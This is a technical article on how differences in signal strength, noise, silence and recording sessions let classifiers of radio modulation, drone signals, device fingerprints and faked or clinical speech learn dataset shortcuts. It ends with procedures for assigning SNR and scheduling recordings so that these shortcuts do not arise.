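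Fixed SNR steps can also reveal the class. *AIMC-Spec* (2026), a dataset of simulated radar pulses, has five SNR levels at −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6 dB. It defines them by pulse power, so they don't depend on bits per symbol. But if someone used these values for Eb/N0, BPSK would have the same five values of Es/N0, while 64-QAM would have 1.8, 4.8, 7.8, 10.8 and 13.8 dB. The two classes would have no level in common, so a network that measured strength to within half a decibel could separate them perfectly. Drawing Eb/N0 from the continuous range between −6 and 6 dB would reduce its accuracy to 82%.

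The effect on overall accuracy is modest when the Eb/N0 range is wide and there are many classes. For the five schemes in the first table, with Eb/N0 uniform over 32 dB, the best classifier using Es/N0 alone is right 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, a network can combine this information with the waveform.

### Power compared with the pattern of points

16-QAM and 64-QAM are hard to tell apart by their waveforms. At equal Eb/N0 and equal noise, the 64-QAM signal has 50% more power than the 16-QAM signal (a ratio of 6/4). The fourth-power ratio from the previous section differs by only about 5%, at 1.32 for 16-QAM and 1.38 for 64-QAM. When signal and noise have equal power, this difference falls below 1%.

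Both measurements vary between recordings because the symbols are random. Even without noise, separating the two schemes with an error rate near 2% takes about 1,100 symbols using the ratio and about 36 using average power. With 16 symbols, the scheme can be identified correctly about 90% of the time from average power and about 60% of the time from the ratio.

A network can do better than this ratio. Without noise, for instance, the points of 16-QAM have three different amplitudes and those of 64-QAM have nine, a difference that can show up after a few dozen symbols. But the network first has to find when the signal passes through the points, and as noise increases, the amplitudes soon blur together.

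### RadioML and its known limits

The RadioML datasets did much to establish deep learning for modulation classification. *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy, 2016) used simulated signals of eleven modulation types, eight digital and three analogue. The average transmit power was normalised to 0 dB and the SNR was spread uniformly from −20 to +20 dB, which avoided the most obvious differences in level between classes. Each example has 128 samples, which cover about 16 symbols at roughly eight samples per symbol.

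Some examples contain too few symbols to be classified by their waveform. 8-PSK has the four points of QPSK and four more between them, so a short 8-PSK signal may happen to use only the QPSK points. O'Shea and colleagues attribute some of the errors that remained at high SNR to this. If signal level also differed between classes in a dataset of such short examples, it would often be the best evidence available.

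*Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification* (Boegner, Gulati and colleagues, 2022) lists several other limits of RadioML. The 2016 version used the same random seeds for the impairments of every modulation type, so all classes went through the same simulated distortions. A network may learn to compensate for these distortions and fail with others, even though the distortions do not reveal the class. The datasets also have no fixed training and test sets. O'Shea and colleagues cut their signals into windows that overlap by half, so a random split can put the same samples in both sets.

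Boegner and colleagues also criticise the very low SNRs, which make many training examples unlearnable. At −20 dB, the noise is 100 times as powerful as the signal. So if the classes also differ in the gain of the whole recording, these examples mainly train the network to classify by gain.

In another test, they trained a small and a large version of EfficientNet, a standard image network, on the 2018 version of RadioML, which has 24 classes. The large version was no more accurate, and both eventually overfitted, continuing to improve on the training data but not on new data. DeepSig, which distributes RadioML, now offers the datasets for "historical and educational usage" and recommends that researchers make their own from real data.

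### Sig53 and the argument for Es/N0

Boegner and colleagues built a larger dataset called Sig53, with 53 modulation types and more than six million examples of 4,096 samples each. They argue that all signal datasets should define SNR as Es/N0. They write that neural networks need balanced power levels and that Eb/N0 gives higher-order schemes more power, which lets a model learn "undesirable shortcuts". They illustrate this with two 1024-QAM signals, one set to an Es/N0 of 10 dB and the other to an Eb/N0 of 10 dB. The second has a visibly lower noise floor, by 10 dB according to the conversion formula.

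In the main version of Sig53, Es/N0 is uniform between −2 and 30 dB. The program also randomly shifts the phase and timing of 90% of the examples and the frequency of 70%. It passes half of the examples through a simulated channel with reflections, and resamples half to between 0.75 and 1.5 times their original length. Each impairment is drawn independently at random, which prevents it from becoming a marker of the class.

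Some of the processing depends on the class. The program randomises the pulse shape for every type except OFDM, which sends many slow streams of symbols side by side on neighbouring frequencies. It filters half of the OFDM signals and smooths the symbol boundaries of the others. The trained networks almost never confused OFDM with another family, probably because of the structure of OFDM itself, but the accuracy figures do not rule out that the special processing helped.

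The argument for Es/N0 is arithmetically sound, but Boegner and colleagues did not train networks under both definitions to test how much the choice matters. Their experiments compare network designs, data augmentation (random changes to the training examples) and freshly generated training data. Comparing the two definitions would be informative because nearly all the errors were between members of the same family, such as QAM schemes of different sizes, and Eb/N0 gives those schemes different strengths. The best network reached 71% accuracy. A similar network trained and tested with Eb/N0 might well score higher and then do worse on signals whose strength is unrelated to the scheme.

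No later test of this kind appears to have been published. *TorchSig 2.0* (Oh, Mullins and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version of TorchSig, the software that generates Sig53. It covers simulated hardware faults and new settings, such as a user-defined SNR range. The software applies one of these faults, a sudden change of gain, to a quarter of the received signals, which varies their absolute power but not their SNR.

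TorchSig's current code draws a level in decibels at random from a uniform range, estimates the signal's spectrum averaged over time, and scales the signal so that the spectrum's highest point is that far above the noise floor. For PSK and QAM signals with the usual pulse shape, the spectrum has a flat top whose height is proportional to the energy per symbol, so the level is close to Es/N0.

The match is poor for signals with a sharp spectral peak. TorchSig now includes a steady tone as a class, and nearly all of the tone's power falls into one or two of the software's default 1,024 frequency bins. When the tone's peak is as high as the flat top of a signal filling half the band, the tone's total power is about 25 dB lower. A network could then learn that tones are weak, although in practice a tone can have any strength.

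One can also argue for letting strength differ between schemes. Many real transmitters choose their scheme to suit the link and use 1024-QAM only when the intended receiver gets a strong signal. A classifier inside that receiver could reasonably use strength as a clue to the scheme. The clue is unreliable at a monitoring station some other distance away, because the signal may arrive there at any strength. A dataset for classifiers inside the intended receiver should take its strengths from measurements of such links, because the offsets in Eb/N0 come from the number of bits per symbol and match the real differences only by chance.

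### Samples per symbol

Equal Es/N0 does not guarantee equal SNR in the recording. The energy of a symbol is spread over all of its samples, and every sample contains noise. If the noise covers the full recorded bandwidth and L is the number of samples per symbol, then

SNR per sample (dB) = Es/N0 (dB) − 10 · log₁₀ L

The SNR per sample is 3 dB below Es/N0 with two samples per symbol and 9 dB below with eight. At the same Es/N0, a class with eight samples per symbol therefore has a 6 dB lower SNR per sample than a class with two. If Es/N0 is uniform over 32 dB in both classes, a classifier can reach 59% accuracy from the SNR per sample alone.

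Signals with equal SNR per sample can still differ in SNR after filtering. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a survey of machine learning for radio, shows two signals that both have an SNR of 0 dB but very different sampling rates. A filter matched to the pulse combines the samples of each symbol and averages out much of the noise, so the constellation of the signal with more samples per symbol becomes much clearer. A network can learn a similar filter. The signals can have equal SNR both before and after filtering only if they have the same number of samples per symbol.

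The clean version of Sig53, which has no added noise or impairments, has this problem. Plain frequency-shift keying (FSK), which encodes bits as jumps between frequencies, has energy far outside its main band, so Boegner and colleagues sampled it eight times per symbol. They sampled the smoother variants, GFSK and GMSK, twice per symbol. If a user adds noise to the clean signals at equal Es/N0, the plain types will have 6 dB lower SNR per sample than the smoother ones.

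For the noisy version, Boegner and colleagues passed the plain FSK signals through a low-pass filter of random width and then reduced their sampling rate, so that their sampling and bandwidth roughly match those of the other classes. Real monitoring systems do something similar when they detect a signal and cut it out of a wider band. OFDM signals have no directly comparable symbol, so the program makes them fill half of the band, which is close to what the other types fill at two samples per symbol.

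Alternatively, the program can vary the sampling in the same way for every class. Persons and colleagues tested seven modulation types at two, four and eight samples per symbol. If every class has the same mixture of rates, the network can't identify a class by its rate and has to handle all the rates.

Neither method works when the symbol rate helps define the class. For *Large-Scale Classification of Shortwave Communication Signals with Machine Learning* (2025), Scholl trained a network on 160 types of shortwave signal, including several that differ mainly in symbol rate. Other types, such as analogue voice, have no symbols, so neither Es/N0 nor Eb/N0 applies to them. Scholl therefore measured the noise over the full 4 kHz of each recording and drew the SNR at random between −10 and +25 dB.

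This definition works for every class, but at the same SNR, the symbols of slower signals stand out more from the noise. PSK31 sends about 31 symbols per second, which is 128 samples per symbol at Scholl's sampling rate of 4 kHz, so its Es/N0 is 21 dB above the SNR of the recording. For PSK250, which is eight times as fast, the difference is 12 dB. At the same SNR, PSK31 therefore has an Es/N0 9 dB higher than PSK250.

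Scholl tested the network on more than 35 hours of real signals from receivers around the world, covering 143 of the 160 types. Accuracy was around 90% at high SNR. This test is better evidence than a simulated one because Scholl did not choose the signals' strengths. But it does not isolate the effect of strength, since some types may usually arrive stronger than others in real recordings too.

### The average power of a constellation

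Differences in power can also come from the coordinates of the constellation points. If a program places every constellation inside the same boundaries, for example between −1 and +1 on each axis, the average power depends on how many points lie near the centre.

Boegner and colleagues place the 16-QAM points at −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 on each axis. The mean square on each axis is (1 + 1/9)/2 = 0.556, so the average power of the constellation is 1.11. They put the PSK points on a circle of radius 1, and they space the points of 4-PAM, which varies only the amplitude, evenly from 0 to 1.

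| Constellation | Average power | Relative to PSK |
|---|---|---|
| PSK, any size | 1.00 | 0 dB |
| 16-QAM | 1.11 | +0.5 dB |
| 64-QAM | 0.86 | −0.7 dB |
| 1024-QAM | 0.71 | −1.5 dB |
| 4-PAM | 0.39 | −4.1 dB |

If the program that adds noise assumes every signal has a power of 1, an SNR setting of 10 dB gives an actual SNR of 10.5 dB for 16-QAM and 5.9 dB for 4-PAM. If it measures each signal's power and scales the noise to match, the SNR is correct but the total power still differs. With two samples per symbol and Es/N0 uniform between −2 and 30 dB, a single threshold on total power can distinguish 4-PAM from PSK about 95% of the time. Boegner and colleagues normalised their data before training, which can remove such differences in scale.

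Recorded signals can have the same problem. *Biologically Inspired Radio Signal Feature Extraction with Sparse Denoising Autoencoders* (2016) describes a test on recordings whose average power differed between modulation types. The researchers scaled the added noise separately for each type so that all types had the same SNR. This was reasonable for measuring how noise affects a trained network, but in a training set it would leave the differences in total power in place.

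Averaging power over a window that includes silence causes a related error. The pulses in *AIMC-Spec* last between 0.5 and 18 microseconds, which is 25 to 900 samples. If a program puts each pulse in a 900-sample window and averages the power over the whole window, it underestimates the power of the shortest pulse by 15.6 dB. It then adds too little noise, so the pulse's signal-to-noise ratio is 15.6 dB higher than its label indicates. The size of this error varies with class if pulse length does. *AIMC-Spec* avoids the error by calculating power over the pulse alone.

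### A procedure for assigning levels

Wong and colleagues advise dataset builders to begin by listing every degradation they expect in use, such as noise, fading and hardware faults, and deciding whether each is essential to the task or a nuisance. Transmitter faults, for example, are essential for identifying individual devices but a nuisance for classifying modulation. The builder should describe exactly how each essential degradation enters the data and vary each nuisance over its whole range.

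Varying signal strength is not enough to make it match across classes. In the example with 65.6% accuracy, the program varied Eb/N0 over the full 32 dB, with the same distribution for every class, and still made 1024-QAM stronger than BPSK. A wide overall range doesn't show that the classes match either. *CSRD2025* (2025), a large synthetic dataset, has SNRs from below −15 dB to above 70 dB, but a histogram of all its signals cannot show whether one modulation type has more of the strong ones.

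For a dataset of modulation types, the steps can go in this order:

1. List the properties that will vary in use and sort them into essential ones and nuisances. The constellation is essential here. Distance, receiver gain, noise, frequency offset and transmitter faults are nuisances.

2. Choose a measure of strength that has the same meaning for every class. Es/N0 is suitable if all the signals have symbols. If some are analogue, use the SNR over a fixed bandwidth and note how far Es/N0 differs between the digital classes.

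3. Give every class the same number of samples per symbol, or draw the number from the same distribution. Where the symbol rate defines the class, calculate the remaining difference with the formula above.

4. Generate the signal, apply the pulse shape and the simulated channel, and then measure the average power P over the part that contains signal. Measuring it earlier would miss any power that the filter or the channel removes, and a channel can affect wide and narrow signals differently. Divide the signal by √P so that its average power is 1.

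5. Draw Es/N0 from one continuous distribution, without reference to the class. If r is the drawn value as a plain ratio and L the number of samples per symbol, the noise power per sample is L/r. For 10 dB and two samples per symbol, that is 2/10 = 0.2. Half of it, 0.1, belongs in I and half in Q. A program that puts 0.2 in each makes the signal 3 dB noisier than its label.

6. Multiply signal and noise together by a random gain, again from the same distribution for every class. This varies the absolute power as distance and receiver settings would. RMS normalisation, which gives every example the same total power, would undo this step, so a builder who plans to normalise can leave it out.

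7. Save every drawn value with the example, including the definition of SNR, the samples per symbol and the gain. Wong and colleagues recommend recording as many parameters as possible, and point out that an SNR without a sampling rate can lead to false comparisons between studies.

8. Measure the finished files. Plot the total power, the SNR per sample and Es/N0 separately for each class, and compare the whole distributions as well as the averages. A gap of 3.0 or 6.0 dB often points to a mistake in counting bits, samples per symbol, or I and Q. A smaller gap, such as the 2 dB between 16-QAM and 1024-QAM, is more likely to come from the constellation.

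## Recording real radio and sound without marking the classes

A program can draw the strength of every simulated signal at random, but a team that records real signals has to move equipment, book rooms and set gains by hand. Recording all the type A units first and then all the type B units is less work. Anything that changes between the two sessions then becomes a difference between the classes, and many of these changes affect signal strength. The distance may differ, as on the two benches. Someone may turn up the receiver's gain for the weaker class. If one class has its own room, a fan in that room adds noise to every recording of that class and no others.

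Suppose the gain varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 3 dB, while the level within a session varies by only 1 dB. If the team records each class in a single, separate session, the two levels will typically differ by 3.4 dB. The earlier formula Φ(d / 2σ) then gives 95% accuracy for a classifier that uses only the level, even though both types transmit at the same power from the same distance.

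Cutting the recordings into pieces makes this hard to notice. If each of the two sessions yields five minutes of signal and the team cuts it into 1,000 pieces, the dataset has 2,000 examples but only two gain values. The team could measure the gap between those values more precisely with more pieces, but would need more sessions to show that the gap was accidental.

Extra recording sessions quickly reduce the chance that a single threshold on signal level separates two classes perfectly. Suppose each class has S separate recordings, and all the levels come from the same distribution, so every ordering of the 2S levels is equally likely. Perfect separation requires every recording of one class to be stronger than every recording of the other, which has a probability of 2 divided by the number of ways to choose S items out of 2S. That is 100% for one recording per class, 33% for two, 10% for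 three and 3% for four. Partial separation remains common, and a classifier that can use several thresholds doesn't need one threshold to separate the classes perfectly.

### Recording identity in drone datasets

Shulman used a random forest to distinguish the two drone types in DroneRF. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each of which applies a series of thresholds to its inputs. Here the inputs were summaries of the spectrum, such as the power in certain frequency bands and the width of the occupied band. If the eight recordings, four of each type, had eight different steady levels, a tree could classify every segment correctly with at most seven thresholds on level. That rule would work perfectly on a random split but be useless for a ninth recording.

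Shulman shows with a theorem by Thomas Cover that several weak cues together make this kind of memorisation even easier. Take N recordings, each described by p measurements that have nothing to do with the class. If no special alignment exists among the recordings, the fraction of all possible labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

C(N, p) = 2^(1−N) · Σ_{k=0}^{p−1} (N−1 choose k)

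For four recordings and two measurements, this is (1 + 3)/8, or one half. When N is at most p, it is 1, so a linear classifier can fit any labelling, even a random one. DroneRF has eight recordings of the two types, and Shulman assumes about 20 features, so a linear classifier could learn which recording belongs to which drone without using anything the drones of one type have in common.

In a simulation, Shulman gave each class eight recordings of 50 segments each, with 20 features per segment. One feature differed between the classes, which allowed an accuracy of about 65% at best. The other 19 varied between recordings but were unrelated to the class.

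| Differences between recordings, relative to the spread within one | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, whole recordings held out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8% | 61.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 49.7% |

More recordings reduced the inflated score only slightly. With 32 per class and the differences set to 2, a random split still gave 97.2%, even though Cover's formula put the chance that a flat boundary could separate the recordings well under 1%. A forest of decision trees isn't limited to flat boundaries, so the formula underestimates the risk for flexible classifiers.

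The right-hand column also shows that a chance-level score does not prove the classes are indistinguishable. An accuracy of 65% was attainable, but the forest did not find the useful feature among 19 distracting ones. The drop on DroneRF from a macro-F1 of 0.74 to 0.46 therefore shows that the high score came from recognising recordings, but not that the two drones have indistinguishable signals. The 0.46 is also approximate, since a second comparison by Shulman that held out whole recordings gave 0.52, which is also close to chance.

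None of these results isolates the effect of signal strength. In the simulation, the distracting features had the same distribution in both classes, so they could not have served as a class-wide shortcut. On DroneRF, the band powers reflect level, but they also reflect many other properties of a recording, such as reflections and nearby Wi-Fi traffic. A direct test would be to train the forest on total power alone, or to rescale all the segments and check whether the inflated score falls. The results do show that a classifier can exploit any steady property of a recording, and receiver level is one of the steadiest.

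Drone detection is the DroneRF task most exposed to a strength shortcut, because the dataset has only one recording without a drone. That recording's gain and noise level fully identify the "no drone" class. Shulman could hold out whole drone recordings for this task, but had to split the single background recording between the training and test sets. The area under the detection curve, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.985 to 0.978. This small drop does not show that the detector ignored the cue, because the test could not remove it.

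Sound datasets have the same structure. *EchoHawk* uses a public collection in which 1,332 drone files come from only 257 recording sessions. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a random forest detected 93.7% of drone clips with a random split and 87.5% with whole sessions held out. The drop is much smaller than on DroneRF, perhaps because there were far more sessions, though the task was also easier. Holding out sessions does not remove the differences in microphones and typical levels between drone and non-drone clips, because all the non-drone clips come from two other collections, one of everyday sounds and one of spoken commands.

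The effects of distance are also harder to remove from sound recordings than the bench example suggests. Sound pressure level falls by 6 dB for each doubling of distance, and air absorbs high frequencies more than low ones. A drone recorded from far away is therefore quieter and duller, and turning up the volume afterwards corrects only the loudness.

### Radio fingerprints after a restart or a change of receiver

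In radio fingerprinting, each class is a single device, and the differences between devices are so faint that almost anything a recording session adds can outweigh them. Researchers have long known that a network trained on one day's recordings often fails on another day's, and they usually blamed changes in how the waves travel between the antennas.

AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, ruled out that explanation by connecting the radios with a cable. Six transmitters of the same model sent the same message to one receiver. When the researchers switched the radios off and on between recordings, a network identified the transmitter in a new recording with an average accuracy of roughly 30% to 60%, compared with 17% for guessing. When they recorded each transmitter for three days without interruption and cut the recording into ten parts, a network misclassified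 only about 1% of the test examples. They concluded that a restart changes the fingerprint, possibly because the radio's software sets some internal values again.

The evidence that restarting has an effect is good, but the 99% result could partly measure how well a network recognises a recording session. Each transmitter had only one uninterrupted recording, so any value that the transmitter or receiver set at the start marked the class in both training and test data. Signal strength is unlikely to explain the result, because the link was a cable at fixed power and the receiver adjusted its gain automatically.

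Some of the fingerprint does survive a restart. AlHazbi and colleagues also converted every 100,000 samples into an image that shows how often the signal falls in each part of the I-Q plane. A network trained on these images from five or more separate recordings exceeded 90% accuracy over the cable after a restart. With raw samples, extra recordings barely improved accuracy. Over a radio link, with the most training recordings, accuracy was about 85% for the images and about 45% for raw samples.

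The receiver also alters the recording. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Receiver-Agnostic and Collaborative Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, recorded ten low-power transmitters with 20 receivers. A network trained on recordings from a cheap receiver was less than 20% accurate on recordings from a better one, compared with 10% for guessing. Even with the same cheap receiver, accuracy fell by 40% over four days. They had divided every signal by its root-mean-square amplitude to stop the network from using received power, so differences in total power cannot explain these failures.

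To fix this, they recorded with many receivers and penalised the network if a second classifier could identify the receiver from the network's internal features. Accuracy then exceeded 75% on all 20 receivers, and 95% on all but the cheapest kind. This works only if each transmitter was recorded with several receivers. If each had only one, removing all traces of the receiver would also remove the evidence about the transmitter.

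*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) reports that networks learn information about the recording location along with each transmitter's fingerprint. Its network distinguished four transmitters with 99.95% accuracy in training. Two hours later, with the transmitters in new positions, it labelled device 4 as device 3 in 98.7% of cases. In another experiment, an intruder's radio imitated the signals that the network had learned. When the intruder sent the same fixed message as the genuine devices, the network identified it as device 4 in 98% of cases. When the messages were random, the network assigned no more than 48% of cases to any one device.

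The paper infers from these confusions that the network had learned features of the receiver's surroundings, because the intruder's own fingerprint was new to it. That is plausible, but nobody tested it, for example by trying to predict a transmitter's position from the network's internal values, and a network with four possible answers has to give an intruder one of them. The drop from 98% to 48% does show that the message mattered. The researchers had also rescaled each device's data separately, which rules out a simple difference in average level between devices. But this rescaling requires knowing which device sent the signal, information that a receiver in use would not have.

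The message itself can also reveal the label. Gopalakrishnan, Cekic and Madhow (2019), in *Robust Wireless Fingerprinting via Complex-Valued Neural Networks*, tried to identify 100 aircraft transmitters. Every message begins with a preamble that is the same for all aircraft, followed by the aircraft's address. A network that received both reached 99.3% accuracy, and one that received only the preamble reached 81.7%. Removing the address was not enough, because the error-checking bits at the end of the message depend on it. When the address was available, accuracy did not change with the noise level, which is a useful warning sign because a faint hardware fingerprint should be harder to recognise in noise.

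With the preamble alone, noisier training data often helped. On test signals below 2 dB SNR, a network trained on signals above 5 dB reached 32% accuracy, and one trained on signals between 2 and 5 dB reached 51%. The noise may force the network to use features that are more robust to noise. However, no test used signals with the same SNR as the training signals, and on test signals above 5 dB, training on the noisiest data gave worse results than training on moderately noisy data.

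When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues then added strong artificial noise to the training signals and a trace to the test signals, accuracy rose from 32% to 52%. When they added noise only to the training signals, accuracy fell to 15% at one setting, and a trace of noise in the test signals brought it back up to 48%. That trace had a hundred-thousandth of the signal's power, far too little to hide anything in signals that were already noisy. The network may have been reacting to some fine digital detail that any added noise destroys. Whatever the reason, a processing step applied to only part of the data can become a cue.

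### Silence in real and faked speech

Research on faked speech offers the best-documented case of recordings that mark their class. The ASVspoof 2019 dataset contains real speech and speech from synthesis and voice-conversion systems. The real recordings tend to begin and end with longer silences than the fake ones. Synthesis systems are usually trained on recordings without such silences, so they produce little silence.

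Silence lowers a recording's average signal strength. If 1.2 seconds of a three-second file are silent, the file's average power is 2.2 dB lower than that of the speech alone. In the silent part, there is also no speech to mask the background noise of the room and microphone.

Researchers report the equal error rate of fake-speech detectors, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector wrongly rejects the same share of real speech as it wrongly accepts of fake speech. Guessing gives 50%. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on only one number per recording, the length of the silence before the first word. Its equal error rate on the evaluation set was 15.1%.

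They also trained a recurrent network on the full audio. Its error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when they trimmed the silence from the test files only. This shows that the network depended on the silence, but some of the increase may have come from testing it on trimmed files when it had never seen any in training. For another detector, RawNet2, the error rate rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when they trimmed the training audio. It is unclear whether they also trimmed the test audio.

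Müller and colleagues object to the uneven length of the silence, which comes from how the files were prepared. They do not object to using silence itself as evidence. A synthesis system may fail to imitate the faint noise of a real microphone, and a detector could fairly use that. Zhang and colleagues later attributed the effect to both the proportion of silence and its content. They also found that fakes from end-to-end synthesis systems remained harder to detect after trimming, even with a retrained detector.

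Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, separated the effects of training and testing. They used WavLM, a speech network pretrained on other data, left its weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its 12 layers. They did this with and without silence at the ends of the files, and tested every classifier both ways. They also tested on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and faked recordings of public figures. These are the error rates for layer 4:

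| Training audio | Test audio | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| With silence | With silence | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| With silence | Trimmed | 7.8% | 17.6% |
| Trimmed | With silence | 5.4% | 16.9% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 6.0% | 15.1% |

On ASVspoof, the classifier trained with silence made five times as many errors when the silence was removed. Silence hardly affected the classifier trained on trimmed files. The dependence appeared in all 12 layers and was strongest in layer 1, where the error rose from 3.2% to 20.7%.

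In In-the-Wild, fakes tend to start with more silence than real recordings, the reverse of the pattern in ASVspoof. The median for fakes is 0.24 seconds, while half of the real recordings have no measurable silence at the start. In the ASVspoof evaluation set, the medians are 0.77 seconds for real speech and 0.05 for fakes. A rule learned from silence on ASVspoof therefore performs at chance or worse on In-the-Wild. Trimming silence from both training and test audio lowered layer 4's error there by about three percentage points, but results vary enough between speakers that the true effect could be zero.

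Trimming after recording has limits. Elabid and Arar removed everything at the ends of a file that was more than 40 dB below its loudest moment. When a click preceded a pause, the cut fell at the click and the pause stayed. A classifier given only the lengths of the remaining silences still had an error rate of about 33%, up from 19% at best before trimming. A stricter threshold of 15 dB removed more than half of the typical real recording, probably including quiet speech.

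*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* reaches similar conclusions with other detectors. Parts without speech were the dominant shortcut in the standard datasets, and trimming them stopped the detectors from depending on them but considerably reduced overall performance. Combining several datasets did not help by itself. This would make sense if every team prepared its real files differently from its faked ones, because each dataset would then add its own shortcut.

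### Five planted cues

Finding a shortcut in existing data doesn't show how strongly a detector would have reacted to a different one. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues, in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures* (2023), planted cues in ASVspoof 2019. They altered every file of one class in the training data and left the other class unchanged. In the test data they altered either the same class, so that the cue still indicated the correct class, or the opposite class, so that it indicated the wrong one.

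They tried five alterations: compressing the files to MP3 at a random bit rate, adding white noise at a random SNR between 0 and 30 dB, multiplying each file by a constant to reach a random loudness within an 18 dB range, replacing a share of the non-speech parts with digital zeros, and applying µ-law encoding, a telephone standard that rounds sample values coarsely.

The detectors were a Gaussian mixture model (a classical statistical method) and two neural networks, LCNN and AASIST. Without alteration, the error rates were 7.9% for the mixture model and 1.4% for the networks. The published table gives identical figures for the two networks in every row, which is probably a misprint, so the network figures below may belong to only one of them. Each cell lists the result when the real speech in the training data was altered, then the result when the faked speech was altered.

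| Alteration | Mixture model, same class in test | Mixture model, opposite class | Networks, same class in test | Networks, opposite class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.00% / 0.00% | 99.99% / 97.85% | 0.01% / 0.01% | 94.00% / 99.93% |
| White noise | 0.00% / 0.01% | 99.98% / 99.99% | 0.00% / 0.00% | 99.98% / 99.98% |
| Loudness | 7.61% / 7.83% | 8.44% / 9.00% | 1.60% / 0.66% | 20.66% / 23.86% |
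| Zeros in non-speech parts | 2.40% / 0.57% | 81.67% / 90.53% | 1.06% / 0.38% | 3.52% / 35.67% |
| µ-law encoding | 0.41% / 0.38% | 78.79% / 82.02% | 0.80% / 0.25% | 48.54% / 41.98% |

A detector with an error rate near 100% does worse than guessing because it still separates the files almost perfectly but reverses the labels. With white noise, the result depended almost entirely on whether a file was noisy, even though the recordings still contained the differences between real and faked voices.

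Noise and loudness are the two alterations closest to signal strength, and their effects differ greatly. Loudness barely affected the mixture model, but the networks did use it, since their error rose from 1.4% to more than 20% when the cue pointed to the wrong class. When Shim and colleagues fitted a regression to the detectors' scores, the coefficient for the planted cue was at most 0.01 for loudness and between 0.53 and 0.60 for noise.

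A level difference between classes may still be harmful. The altered files were spread over 18 dB, so many of them probably had the same loudness as unaltered files, whereas noise at up to 30 dB below the speech would make most altered files noisier than the originals. A steady 6 dB difference between classes would be a clearer cue than the random loudness in this experiment, but Shim and colleagues did not test that. The noise result matters for recording campaigns because recording one class in a room with a fan has roughly the same effect as the white noise they added.

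The MP3 result shows that signal strength is one of several cues a classifier can use. If a team stores one class as compressed files and the other as uncompressed files, the compression can still mark every example's class even when all the signal levels match.

### Alzheimer's disease and background noise

Networks can also exploit cues that nobody planted, as clinical recordings show. The Pitt corpus is a set of interviews in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024), Liu, Feng and colleagues cut out all the speech, joined the remaining silent stretches of each interview and trained a speech network on them. It identified the patients with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 97.2% on the complete recordings.

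| Recordings | Complete | Silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt corpus, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt corpus, after noise reduction and amplitude normalisation | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin interviews with the same picture | 81.0% | 57.3% |
| ADReSS, a cleaned selection from Pitt | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo, another cleaned selection | 77.7% | 61.3% |

The length of individual pauses could be a real symptom, but it is unlikely to explain the result, because Liu and colleagues joined the silent stretches into one piece. They suspect background noise and other properties of the recording environment. In another test, they trained the network only on the speech of the people being examined, then tested it only on the interviewer's voice. It still identified 83% of the cases correctly on the Pitt corpus, compared with 64% for the Mandarin interviews. An interviewer may speak differently to a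 patient, but that is unlikely to explain an accuracy of 83%.

Raw accuracy may overstate the cue that remains after cleaning. The silence experiment on the Pitt corpus used about 260 samples, roughly one for each of the 168 patients and 99 healthy speakers. If the samples had the same proportions, always answering "Alzheimer's" would be right 63% of the time, which matches the accuracy after cleaning. In ADReSSo, the two groups are almost equal in size, so chance does not easily explain the 61.3% accuracy. Some background difference may have survived the cleaning there, or the silent stretches may have contained traces of speech.

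Liu and colleagues reduced the noise and normalised the amplitude together, so we can't tell from their results how much of the shortcut was loudness and how much was noise. Both changes address signal strength in the broad sense, and together they removed nearly all of the shortcut. Jouaiti and Ma, working on dysarthria, also got the better score from the stretches without speech, but they had only 15 speakers. The Pitt result is based on many more speakers and on comparisons with other recordings of the same task.

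*Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2020), which introduced the ADReSS challenge, lists variations in audio quality among the biases that researchers often overlook. But according to *Linguistic Features Extracted by GPT-4 Improve Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2024), the noise removal in ADReSS also deleted significant sections of speech and left several files with little or no intelligible voice, so its researchers went back to the original recordings. That is reasonable for a method based mainly on what people say, but it would bring back the background cue for a classifier that uses the audio itself.

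Comparing average noise levels between groups cannot rule out differences in their backgrounds either. In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in estimated SNR between patients and healthy speakers in ADReSSo, yet the parts of the recordings without speech again predicted the diagnosis better than chance. Adding noise to the recordings changed up to 51% of the predictions in one of their classifiers, compared with 8% for added echo. This shows that the classifiers are fragile, but not that they used noise as a cue, because a classifier can react badly to noise that never indicated the class in training.

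### A recording protocol

These differences are easier to prevent during recording than to remove afterwards. The most effective step is to record every class in every session. In the example with a 3 dB variation in gain, ten separate sessions per class would still leave the average levels about 1 dB apart. If both classes are recorded in the same session at the same gain setting, the variation affects them equally and cancels out.

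For the two transmitter types, a schedule for four sessions could look like this:

| Session | Gain | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | A near | B near | B far | A far |
| 2 | High | B near | A near | A far | B far |
| 3 | High | A far | B far | B near | A near |
| 4 | Low | B far | A far | A near | B near |

Each type has the same number of recordings at every combination of bench and gain, so the planned variation in signal strength can't be used to predict the type. Each combination of type and bench is also recorded once in each position, from first to fourth, so any drift as the receiver warms up affects both types about equally. The team should use different units of each type from session to session, or the classifier may learn to recognize the units instead of the type.

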